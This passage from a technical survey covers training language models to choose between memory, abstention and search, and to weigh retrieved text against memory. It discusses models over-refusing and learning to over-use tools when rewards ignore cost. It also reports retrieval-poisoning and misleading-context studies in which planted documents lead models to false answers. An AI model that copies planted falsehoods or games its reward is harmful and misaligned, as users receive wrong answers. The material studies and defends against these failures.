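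Some questions have correct answers that are missing from the answer key. One of Gekhman and colleagues' examples of an unknown fact is "Where is Benedict located?", with the answer "Hubbard County". That is correct for Benedict, Minnesota, but there are also places called Benedict in Kansas and Nebraska. A model that knows all three could be marked wrong every time. None of the three labels suits this question, because the assistant should ask which Benedict the user means.

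Lucky guesses make a model look better informed than it is. If it answers yes-or-no questions at random, it gets at least five out of ten right 62% of the time. Open questions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a model's guesses are not independent. If it says "the United States" whenever it doesn't recognise a town, it will be right ten times out of ten about an American town it has never encountered. Repeated sampling can't reveal this, but replacing the town's name with an invented one might. If the model gives the same answer, its success with the real name is weak evidence of knowledge.

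Outdated answer keys do more damage because they reward stale answers. Suppose a key from early 2021 lists Yoshihide Suga as prime minister of Japan. A model whose knowledge ends at the same time will name him in every sample, and the procedure will label the question "answer". Fine-tuning then teaches the model to name Suga without searching, even though he has left office. If a newer model names a later prime minister, the grader marks it wrong. Answers found through search are also marked wrong, because current pages no longer give Suga as prime minister, so the procedure labels the question "abstain" even though a search would answer it. Refreshing the key before each round of training helps, but answers can still change after the assistant is released. The developer should therefore identify questions with changing answers first and label them "look up" whatever their solve rate.

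Even a correct label applies only to the model that produced it. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing such labels across models with different base models, because their knowledge differs. Reusing last year's labels for a new, smaller model is the same mistake as copying ChatGPT's answers, since both train it on another model's knowledge. Fine-tuning also improves a model's recall when the facts are half-known and worsens it when they are new, so labels made beforehand may be outdated. Lin and colleagues therefore train the model to solve problems before they sample the answers used for the labels.

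### The model's own estimate and agreement among samples

Sampling every question many times takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for signals that take less, such as the model's own probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated when choosing between explicit options, although the question's format affected the result. They built on this by asking models to judge whether a given answer was true. They also trained a model to predict whether it would know the answer to a question, using the share of correct sampled answers as the target. Such a predictor estimates the solve rate without sampling each new question, but the developer needs measured solve rates to train it.

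Gekhman and colleagues compared their groups, which were based on repeated sampling, with the first of these methods. They asked the model for the probability that the correct answer was true and treated facts with a low probability as unknown. When both methods labelled the same share of questions unknown, the model later answered many more of the questions labelled by its own estimate than of those labelled by repeated sampling. Repeated sampling was therefore better at finding facts the model lacked, although the researchers describe this comparison as preliminary.

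Measuring agreement among samples doesn't require an answer key. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and calculated their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is now the share of samples with a particular answer. If seven answers are identical, the entropy is 0.61 when the other three agree with one another and 0.94 when they all differ. They then labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". That proportion is arbitrary, because a strong model may know 80% of the answers and a weak one 20%.

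In most of their tests, training on agreement worked as well as or better than training on graded answers. But agreement doesn't show whether an answer is a fact or a widespread misconception, and Elbadry and colleagues found that it fails on stale answers. It is best suited to material without an answer key, such as a company's archive of customer questions.

A model's tool calls are a much worse guide to its ability than the agreement among its answers. Zeng and colleagues found that answers to their maths problems agreed more as the solve rate rose, but the number of tool calls didn't track ability. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without help, and often made none on problems it almost never solved.

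### When a familiar name triggers an answer

Some signals of what a model knows are available before it writes an answer. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched small open models for internal features that respond to names. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal numbers into many features. Some features were active when the model recognised a film, city or athlete, and others when it did not. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a chat model refuse questions about well-known subjects, and strengthening a "known" feature made it answer questions about subjects that didn't exist.

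*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore says which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to guess for the invented name Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model made up an answer.

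The same thing can happen without intervention, because a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact being asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not recall a paper he had written. Many questions combine a familiar name with a fact the model may not know, such as when a famous bridge opened.

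A developer should therefore measure solve rates for each question rather than for each subject. The training data should also include pairs of questions about the same well-known person, one the model can answer and one it can't. If every "I don't know" example concerns an obscure name, the model can get them all right by checking whether the name is familiar, and it will still confabulate about Karpathy. These features are a promising signal that takes little compute to obtain for developers with access to the weights, but developers should test them on such pairs before using them as labels.

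### Fine-tuning on the labels

R-Tuning was an early method of this kind. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. This gives the model practice in stating its uncertainty, but it still trains the model on facts it lacks. They trained for only one pass, which probably limited the harm from training on such facts, since Gekhman and colleagues found that this harm appears with longer training.

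Zhang and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is calculated by ranking a model's answers by confidence. The score is 100 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and about equal to the model's accuracy if confidence is unrelated to correctness. The next table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on subjects absent from the training data. ParaRel contains short factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

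| Model | ParaRel: ordinary | ParaRel: R-Tuning | MMLU: ordinary | MMLU: R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| 13 billion parameters | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

The largest model gained 10 to 13 points, while the smaller ones gained little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. That seems fair for the 13-billion-parameter model, but two of the six comparisons show the opposite. The smallest model failed on MMLU because its scores there are near the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so most of its "I am sure" labels must have come from lucky guesses.

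R-Tuning also led the models to refuse between 87% and 99% of unanswerable questions. A high rate is weak evidence that a model refuses selectively, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. To detect over-refusal, a developer has to count refusals of questions the model could have answered.

In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used training examples of which half were facts the model did not know, and replaced the answers to those examples with "I don't know". At its best point in training, the model trained on the original answers got 43.0% of the test questions right and 57.0% wrong. The model trained on the relabelled examples answered only 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones and abstained on 41, which is about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones than the first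 model gave.

The relabelled model is better if a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as an abstention, which is true for most assistants. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also didn't fall when training went on for 50 passes. But it lost 7 of 43 right answers, about one in six, and a user who asks one of those questions will find the model worse. If the assistant has a search tool, the developer can recover many of those answers by replacing "I don't know" with a search request in every training example where a search finds the answer.

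Examples of abstention seem to carry over to new questions because models treat unfamiliar questions alike. Gekhman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kang and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model answers unknown questions confidently if its training examples contain confident answers to such questions, and abstains if they contain "I don't know". This finding is the best support for Schulman's account of guessing. It also means that example answers written with the help of a search should include the search. In other work that Gekhman and colleagues cite, a model became less factual after fine-tuning on answers that another model had produced with retrieved text.

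Developers can also use solve rates to build preference pairs. Zeng and colleagues did this with school maths problems, pairing correct solutions that used few tool calls with solutions that used too many. Training on these pairs cut the tool use of a 32-billion-parameter model by 83% and raised its accuracy by 3%. Maths suits this method because answers can be checked exactly and never go out of date. Nobody has shown an equally large reduction for questions about people or events, where skipping a search can produce an outdated answer.

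Meta has adopted at least part of this approach. According to Gekhman and colleagues, it made sure that the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models were consistent with what the models had learned in pretraining. Fixed labels can become outdated, however, because they describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. By the end, the model may have forgotten some facts labelled "answer" and become able to recall others labelled "abstain". The developer can sample again and relabel between rounds of fine-tuning, or use reinforcement learning, which grades the model's current answers throughout training.

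## Teaching the choice between memory and tools by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts, so the model can practise choosing between memory and search. But the model learns whatever behaviour gets the most reward, and if the reward depends only on correct answers, it can learn to search for almost everything.

### Rewarding correct answers only

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave models with 3 and 7 billion parameters a search tool over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model reasons in writing and writes a query if it finds that it lacks some knowledge. Software runs the query and adds the three best passages to the context, and the model continues until it answers or reaches a step limit. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The training questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real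 Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles.

Retrieved passages appear in the middle of the model's own text, so ordinary training would treat them as if the model had written them. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages' tokens from the training calculation. When they included those tokens, the larger model's average score on seven test sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

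Search helped this model a lot. It scored 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search tool, and 30.4% without reinforcement learning when software fetched passages once for every question. The model also searched more as training went on.

It rose because training did not penalize searches. If the search cost in the cost rule is zero, searching is the better choice whenever q exceeds p, even by a hundredth of a percentage point. Zeng and colleagues derive the same condition and conclude that overuse is rational for a model that is not penalized for using tools. Training gives the model no incentive to learn which questions it could answer from memory, because an unnecessary search does not reduce the reward if the answer is still right. When Lin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model that Jin's team had released, it searched on every question, although it could answer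 27.6% of them from memory.

Rewarding only correctness doesn't always increase tool use. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes a model that plays Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Its tool calls rose from fewer than one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose too. But in *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), which trains a model to use image tools, calls fell from 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12, apparently without an explicit penalty for making them. Whether tool use rises or falls probably depends on how often the tool helps with the training questions. If most of those questions are obscure, the model may learn to search even for well-known facts, such as the capital of France.

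### Charging for each search

The obvious remedy is to penalize searches. Lin and colleagues tested a simple version in which a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 for each search, and a wrong answer earns 0. The penalty applies only to correct answers because otherwise a wrong answer after searching would earn less than a wrong guess, and the model would learn not to search on hard questions.

A charge of 0.05 looks small beside a reward of 1. Under the cost rule, it should make the model skip a search only if memory is less than 5 percentage points behind search in accuracy. But many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use the rewards directly. GRPO takes a group of attempts at the same question and turns each reward r into an advantage:

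A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, two from memory and two with one search each, and all four are right. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.975 and their standard deviation is 0.025, so the attempts from memory have an advantage of +1 and the searches −1. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, for two right answers and two wrong ones, have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which again gives +1 and −1. Training therefore pushes the model away from an unnecessary search as hard as it pushes it away from a wrong answer. A penalty of 0.01 or 0.5 would have the same effect in the first group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels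 out the size of the penalty.

The next table shows how the advantages change when memory fails and both searches succeed.

| Attempts from memory | Rewards (memory, memory, search, search) | Advantages from memory | Advantage of each search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1, 1, 0.95, 0.95 | +1, +1 | −1 |
| One right | 1, 0, 0.95, 0.95 | +0.66, −1.73 | +0.54 |
| Both wrong | 0, 0, 0.95, 0.95 | −1, −1 | +1 |

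Training discourages searching most on questions the model can answer from memory, which is what a developer wants. But a model often can't distinguish these from similar questions that it gets wrong. Suppose a model always gives the same answer from memory to each of ten similar questions, and seven of the answers are right. A search would find the right answer to all ten. Searching has an advantage of −1 in the groups for the seven questions the model gets right from memory, and +1 in the other three groups. Because the seven outweigh the three, the model learns to answer all ten from memory. This avoids ten searches, which would have reduced the total reward by 0.5, but the three wrong answers reduce it by 3.

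A developer can avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Searching then has an advantage of −0.025 in seven groups and +0.475 in three, so the model learns to search.

Lin and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. A penalty of 0.05 cut a 3-billion-parameter model's average number of searches per question from 1.64 to 0.77. Raising the penalty to 0.25 cut the average only to 0.67. They didn't test the version without the division, so their results don't prove that the division explains why the larger penalty had so little further effect.

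The penalty for searching can also have no effect on what the model learns. If every attempt in a group includes one search and gives the right answer, all the rewards are 0.95 and there is no difference to learn from. *CARE-PO* (2026), a study of controlling how often models call tools, notes that efficiency rewards can equalise a group's scores in this way. A model that already searches every time may never learn to answer from memory, even when it could. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that a strong penalty early in training makes the model avoid tools before it has learned when they help. Developers can reduce both risks by first teaching the model to search, adding the penalty later, and making sure that every group includes some attempts without a search.

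### Adjusting the charge to the question

A flat penalty also applies to searches that a question needs. In *OTC* (short for "optimal tool calls"), Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare m, the number of calls in an attempt, with n, the smallest number that has produced a right answer to that question during training. A right answer earns the full reward if m equals n and less if m is higher. If n is 0, because the model has already answered the question correctly without any calls, they multiply the reward by cos(mπ / (2m + c)), where c is a constant. If c were 4, for example, the multiplier would be 0.87 for one call, 0.71 for two and 0.59 for three. Wrong answers earn nothing. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) uses a similar reward, which favours the attempts in a group that call the search tool less.

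Wang and colleagues report up to 73.1% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy. In a later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, they also hope to prevent "cognitive offloading", in which a model comes to rely on tools instead of its own reasoning. Other groups' results with OTC are mixed. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, adding OTC's efficiency term cut tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on two tests. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC reduced accuracy on mathematics, by 14.2% in one case. However, AdaTIR is a competing method, and the comparison allowed OTC three calls per problem and AdaTIR only one.

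*CARE-PO* points out that the minimum n also changes during training, because it depends on what the model happens to do. A single lucky guess can set it to 0, and later attempts that look the answer up then earn less than another lucky guess would.

IKEA, another design from 2025, adds a small reward for searching even when the answer is wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the formula. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, and a limit of three searches, the rewards are:

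| Searches | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The 0.05 reward for a failed search encourages the model to keep trying on hard questions. It has a large effect in GRPO, because rewards of 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0 again give advantages of +1 and −1. The reward is useful if better queries would eventually find the answer, but it also trains the model to search for things nobody knows, such as Shakespeare's last words.

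*SAAS* (2026) sets the penalty for searching according to whether the model needs to search. If it doesn't, each search reduces the reward by a fixed amount. If it does, only searches beyond the necessary minimum reduce the reward, and if the need is unclear, there is no penalty. As in the simple version, the penalty applies only to fully correct answers. SAAS also calculates advantages separately for attempts with and without access to the search tool, so it never compares an attempt from memory directly with a search. In the example of ten similar questions, necessary searches on the three the model misremembers would carry no penalty. The model would still have to learn to recognise questions like those three after training.

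### AdaSearch and the search-decision F1

In AdaSearch, which dates from December 2025, Lin and colleagues don't charge for searches at all. They teach the model to answer questions first, and then to decide whether it needs to search:

1. The model attempts each question ten times from memory and five times with the search tool. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The two sets of attempts form separate groups.
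2. The researchers label each training question "yes" if the trained model's solve rate from memory is at least 0.5, and "no" otherwise.
3. A new prompt asks the model to reason about whether it knows enough to answer, and then to reply yes or no. It earns 1 if its reply matches the label.
4. In use, the model first makes this decision. A second prompt then tells it either to answer from memory or to search.

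AdaSearch gives the decision whether to search its own reward. When training instead penalizes each search, one reward covers both the answer and the choice of source, so the model gets no separate signal about either. Developers can also inspect an explicit decision. In a check by another model, 44% of AdaSearch's responses contained a clear judgement of whether the model's own knowledge was enough, compared with 7% of Search-R1's. However, the written reasoning may not be what determines the decision.

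To measure the decisions, Lin and colleagues define a search-decision F1. A question counts as "search not needed" if the model can answer it correctly from memory. If the model searched, they test its memory separately. Precision is the share of skipped searches that the model really didn't need. Recall is the share of questions it could answer from memory on which it skipped the search. F1 combines the two:

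F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always searches gets an F1 of 0, however accurate its answers are. If a model never searches, its recall is 1 and its precision is its accuracy from memory, p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Lin and colleagues list an F1 equal to p for such models, which doesn't follow from their formula. Their 3-billion-parameter model that never searches should score about 36 instead of 23.1. The corrected score is the more useful baseline, because a model can reach it without making any decisions about when to search.

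The next table shows their main results for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over seven test sets. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match the answer key.

| Training method | Exact match | Search-decision F1 | Precision | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 0.1 | 39.0 | 1.64 |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.1 | 0.77 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 0.88 |
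| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 45.1 | 1.08 |

AdaSearch made a third fewer searches than Search-R1 and was about 2 percentage points less accurate, while the simple search penalty lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The four methods ranked in the same order for accuracy on a Llama model of the same size. AdaSearch's lead over IKEA in accuracy is less certain. When Lin and colleagues repeated the Qwen test with some randomness in the choice of tokens, AdaSearch scored 35.2 and IKEA 35.0. AdaSearch still led in F1, by 53.6 to 47.9.

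Precision is the most important column for anyone relying on the answers. Even after AdaSearch training, the model was right only 45% of the time when it skipped a search. Some of the questions it got wrong were too hard for search as well, but the low precision is also partly due to the threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased precision to 56% and exact match to 36.8, but lowered F1 to 46.2 because the model looked up more things it already knew.

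F1 gives an unnecessary search the same weight as a wrongly skipped one. In the earlier example of the cost rule, a wrong answer cost 10 and a search 0.5, so a developer with similar costs should prefer the higher threshold despite its lower F1. At those costs, the four methods in the table average between about 6.9 and 7.1 per question, so the savings from fewer searches roughly offset the cost of lower accuracy. If a wrong answer costs 100, Search-R1, which always searches, has the lowest average cost of the four.

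Reinforcement learning may not be essential for step 3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same yes-or-no labels gave Qwen an exact match of 37.0 and an F1 of 51.1, close to the full method. On Llama, it did worse than the full method, scoring 36.6 and 55.6 against 39.0 and 60.6. Ordinary fine-tuning is a reasonable place to start for a developer who already has the labels.

Searching less also reduces exposure to harmful pages. Lin and colleagues put a malicious document at the top of the first search results, and it misled Search-R1 in 91.7% of cases and AdaSearch in 76.7%. AdaSearch searched on only 80% of those questions, so when it did search, the document apparently misled it no less often than Search-R1.

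### Why a fixed Wikipedia can't teach freshness

Search-R1 and AdaSearch both train on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with fixed answer keys. An outdated key rewards stale answers, and because the old Wikipedia agrees with the key, a search never shows the model that a fact has changed since its training data ended.

Better search decisions on such data could therefore produce more stale answers. Search-R1 would look up the current prime minister because it looks up everything. AdaSearch trains the model to skip the search if it can reproduce the answer key, so the model may learn to rely on its memory of office holders. Lin and colleagues did not test this. They judged search decisions only by whether the model knew the answer in the key, so their F1 score does not measure whether it recognises facts that may be out of date.

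To teach a model to look up facts that may have changed, a developer has to include training questions about facts that changed after the model's effective cutoff, alongside facts of the same kind that didn't. Each question needs a date in the prompt, a search tool that returns pages available on that date, and an answer key for the same date. A developer can build this from stored copies of news sites and dated records such as Wikidata. The data should also include questions about the past, such as who was prime minister in 1985, so that the model doesn't learn to search whenever it sees the name of an office. Some kinds of office should appear only in the test, to check that the model applies what it learned to offices it wasn't trained on. The developer has to renew the collection for each new model, because a model with a later cutoff can answer the old questions about changed facts from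 memory.

If office holders serve four years on average, about 31% of the names will have changed 18 months after the cutoff. In a group where the name hasn't changed, memory is right and the flat penalty has its full effect in discouraging searches. About seven groups in ten are like this, so the model learns to answer from memory, as it did with the ten similar questions. Sorting questions by whether memory was right, as SAAS does, doesn't solve the problem, because questions whose names haven't changed would count as needing no search. The developer should remove the search penalty for the whole kind of fact, whether or not a particular name has changed.

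### Tool overuse in mathematics

In their April 2026 study of mathematics, Zeng and colleagues gave models a tool that runs Python code and found that the number of calls had little to do with what a model could solve alone. When all the available tools were irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models about 37% of the time.

Training on correct answers alone made the overuse worse. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, tool calls by a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem, more than the researchers estimated a correct solution could reasonably need.

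They then reduced the overuse in two ways. The preference training described earlier cut tool use by 82.8% in ReTool-32B but by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. The other method was a balanced reward, which subtracted 0.05 from the score of a right answer for each tool call and used groups of 32 attempts. It cut calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model, from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger one.

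The same penalty of 0.05 reduced the accuracy of Lin and colleagues' model much more. One likely reason is that a model can often do a calculation without running code, but it can't work out a birthplace it never learned. Zeng and colleagues also started with models that already made several calls per problem, so training could remove many calls before it removed useful ones. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to search engines.

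Their claim that tools lower accuracy on simple problems may reflect the way they sorted problems. The same eight attempts that classified a problem as simple (at least four right) or complex also seem to have supplied its score without tools. For example, a model might solve a problem half the time, with or without a tool. Its score without tools would average 61% if luck put it in the simple group and 31% if luck put it in the complex group. With the tool, it would average 50% in either group. The tool would therefore appear to lower accuracy by 11 points on simple problems and raise it by 19 on complex ones.

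Combining the two groups removes this bias. The table shows combined results for four models on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths problems, using the group sizes that Zeng and colleagues report. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without tools, then with them.

| Model | Simple problems | Complex problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 95.3 → 91.5 |
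| Gemini 3 | 98.0 → 86.5 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 85.2 → 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 → 94.2 | 9.0 → 20.1 | 96.4 → 91.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 → 97.6 | 8.1 → 10.3 | 96.1 → 94.6 |

With tools, Gemini 3 scored 11.5 points lower on simple problems and 51 points higher on complex ones, but 2.2 points lower overall. All four models did slightly worse overall with tools, so some harm is probably real. The results from 1,024 samples per problem support this, because the researchers sorted those problems much more accurately and ran the attempts with tools separately. Qwen3-8B still did worse with tools on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without them.

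The test may have had problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36% overall without tools and 70% with them, but 36% is implausibly low for a model of its generation on school arithmetic. The low score seems more likely to come from a mistake in reading the model's answers than from a lack of ability.

### Rewarding abstention during search

Most of the rewards above give "I don't know" 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better choice for a model that doesn't know. *BAPO* (2026) rewards "I don't know" when no attempt in the group finds the right answer. With an ordinary reward for correctness, the model learns nothing from such a group, because every attempt earns 0. With BAPO's reward, the attempts that abstain get a positive advantage and the wrong answers get a negative one.

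This reward can reinforce itself, because the more the model abstains, the more often abstaining earns a reward, even though the question is no harder. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly after searching. If all eight attempts in a group give an answer, the chance that none is right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If six attempts abstain and only two answer, that chance is 64%. BAPO can therefore turn the reward off. Early in training, this depends on how often the model abstains, and later it depends on how varied the model's attempts are.

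BAPO's rule also rewards abstaining less often than many developers would want. If a model has a 50% chance of being right, all eight answers in a group are wrong only 0.4% of the time, so the model is rarely rewarded for abstaining. Under the illustrative penalties, though, it should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 80%.

Most of the evidence on training search decisions comes from small models. Lin and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues' experiments with 32-billion-parameter models cover only mathematics. A larger model stores more facts, so it should be able to skip more searches, but the names of office holders in its memory go out of date just as quickly.

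A developer can also improve the decision without retraining the model. *To Call or Not to Call* finds that models' judgement of whether they need a tool often differs from whether they really do. The researchers trained small estimators on the models' internal numbers to predict the need for a tool and how much it would help. For most of the open models tested, letting the estimators decide gave better results than letting the model decide.

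## Weighing the context against memory

A model that has learned when to search still has to choose whether to rely on what it finds. Researchers call a contradiction between text in the context and the model's memory a knowledge conflict. The text may be a retrieved page, a document the user pasted in, a claim the user made in conversation, or a note saved from an earlier session, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

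### What each source can settle

A user who pastes in a lease and asks how much notice it requires wants the notice period in that lease, even if the model remembers that most leases require more. If the document seems to contain a mistake, the assistant should report the text as it stands and mention the mistake separately, because silently correcting it would misreport the document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes such silent changes to alignment training, post-training meant to make a model helpful and honest. The changes it scores include weakening "proved" to "suggests" and calling a claim "debunked" when the document presents it as fact.

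If the user asks about the world and supplies an article as background, the article is only evidence, and the assistant should treat it like a page it had found itself.

An assistant should trust a retrieved page over its memory when the page is more likely to be right. Suppose the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. If p is the chance that memory is right and s is the chance that a page of this quality is right, the odds in favour of the page are s(1 − p) / [p(1 − s)]. For an office holder's name learned 18 months ago, p was about 0.66 in the earlier example, so if s = 0.95, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the page. For a stable, well-known fact with p = 0.99, the odds are about 5 to 1 against the same page. The assistant should therefore believe a decent news site about who runs a ministry, but trust its memory that the Battle of Hastings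 was in 1066 if the same site says 1166.

Users are the best authority on themselves. If a user says she is allergic to penicillin, nothing in the model's weights could contradict her. Her claims about public facts are evidence like any other, and repeating them more firmly doesn't make them stronger evidence. Models need specific training to treat users' claims this way, because post-training can make them agree more with those claims, according to earlier work cited in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026). *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) offers a useful way to test this. The prompt contains a claim from the user, a claim from a document, or both in either order, and the system prompt can restrict which sources the model may use.

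On the user's own affairs, the assistant should trust a saved note over its memory, and trust anything the user says now over the note. A note about a public fact, such as a train fare the assistant looked up in March, is an old search result, so the assistant should look the fare up again before relying on it.

### Whether the text contains an answer

A page can be accurate and on the right subject without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Because the answer doesn't have to be true, a model can judge sufficiency without an answer key, but a false page can also be sufficient.

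In 93% of 115 human-labelled examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer the question. It judged the text insufficient 55.4% of the time in one standard set of multi-step questions.

Retrieved text made 2024 models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval but only 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. When the text was insufficient, leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, sometimes by guessing between two options and sometimes by supplying a missing step from memory. Always abstaining in such cases would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results with a small classifier that decided when to abstain, based on both the sufficiency of the text and the model's own confidence. Among the questions answered, the share of correct answers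 rose by up to 10%.

Answering without enough evidence is still the more common fault. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models by asking each question twice, once with a text that supports an answer and once with a text that doesn't. A model that always answers or always abstains can get only one of each pair right. In most of the errors, the model made up an answer when the text was insufficient.

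### Copying false pages and overriding true ones

When a page answers the question but contradicts a model's memory, the model can copy a wrong answer from the page although its memory was right, or keep a wrong answer from memory although the page was right. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both errors in six models. They paired 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news with documents containing the answers, then altered those answers by varying amounts. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o copied the document's wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both models kept their own wrong answer 4% of the time.

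Models resisted large errors better than small ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the reference document gave 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when shown the correct document and 45 mg when shown an altered one, but it returned to 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. The reverse would be safer, because a pharmacist would notice 300 mg at once but might miss 45 mg. Models also copied the document more readily when they had been less confident in their own answer. That is sensible when a model has only partly learned a fact, but it doesn't help when the model is confident in an outdated answer.

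How often models follow the context over their memory varies widely between studies. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which a model kept to its memory 47% of the time, with a later one in which models followed the context 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped a name in an existing passage, while the later one used fluent new text written to support the false answer. The quality of the false evidence could explain the gap. A developer who tests only with swapped names may therefore conclude that a model is more resistant to false context than it is.

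Newer models still copy convincing falsehoods. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers began with 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that every model got right at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote a document supporting the wrong answer. When given these documents in multiple-choice tests, the models chose the wrong answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their memory more often than the other three. All five were better at resisting the false claims in an older test set, probably because those claims are more obviously false.

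Small models rarely answer correctly when the context is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three of them false passages and examined the 2,350 cases in which they answered. The models repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of these cases, gave a different wrong answer in 36.2%, and answered correctly in 4.3%. The copying rate understates the harm, because the false passages also led to wrong answers that they didn't contain.

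Worked examples in a prompt can mislead a model more than a false statement does. *When Context Misleads* (2026) combined false statements with examples that apply them, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the factually correct answer only 13.56% of the time. In Qwen3 models without post-training, removing the examples raised this rate by about 30 percentage points, while removing only the statement raised it by 7.5 points. Because the Gemini test included such examples, its result is a poor guide to how the model treats an ordinary web page. The result is still a good reason to check the examples in a system prompt for mistakes.

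### Why fixing one error can worsen the other

A developer could try to reduce copying by telling the model to be suspicious. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a prompt of this kind. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation.) They took 2,250 questions from three standard collections and prepared two contexts for each, one with the original text and one that a model had altered. The alterations were of four types: a swapped name, a shifted date, a logical contradiction and distracting evidence. The prompt had five steps:

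1. State the answer that the context supports.
2. State the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the claim that causes the conflict and check it against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

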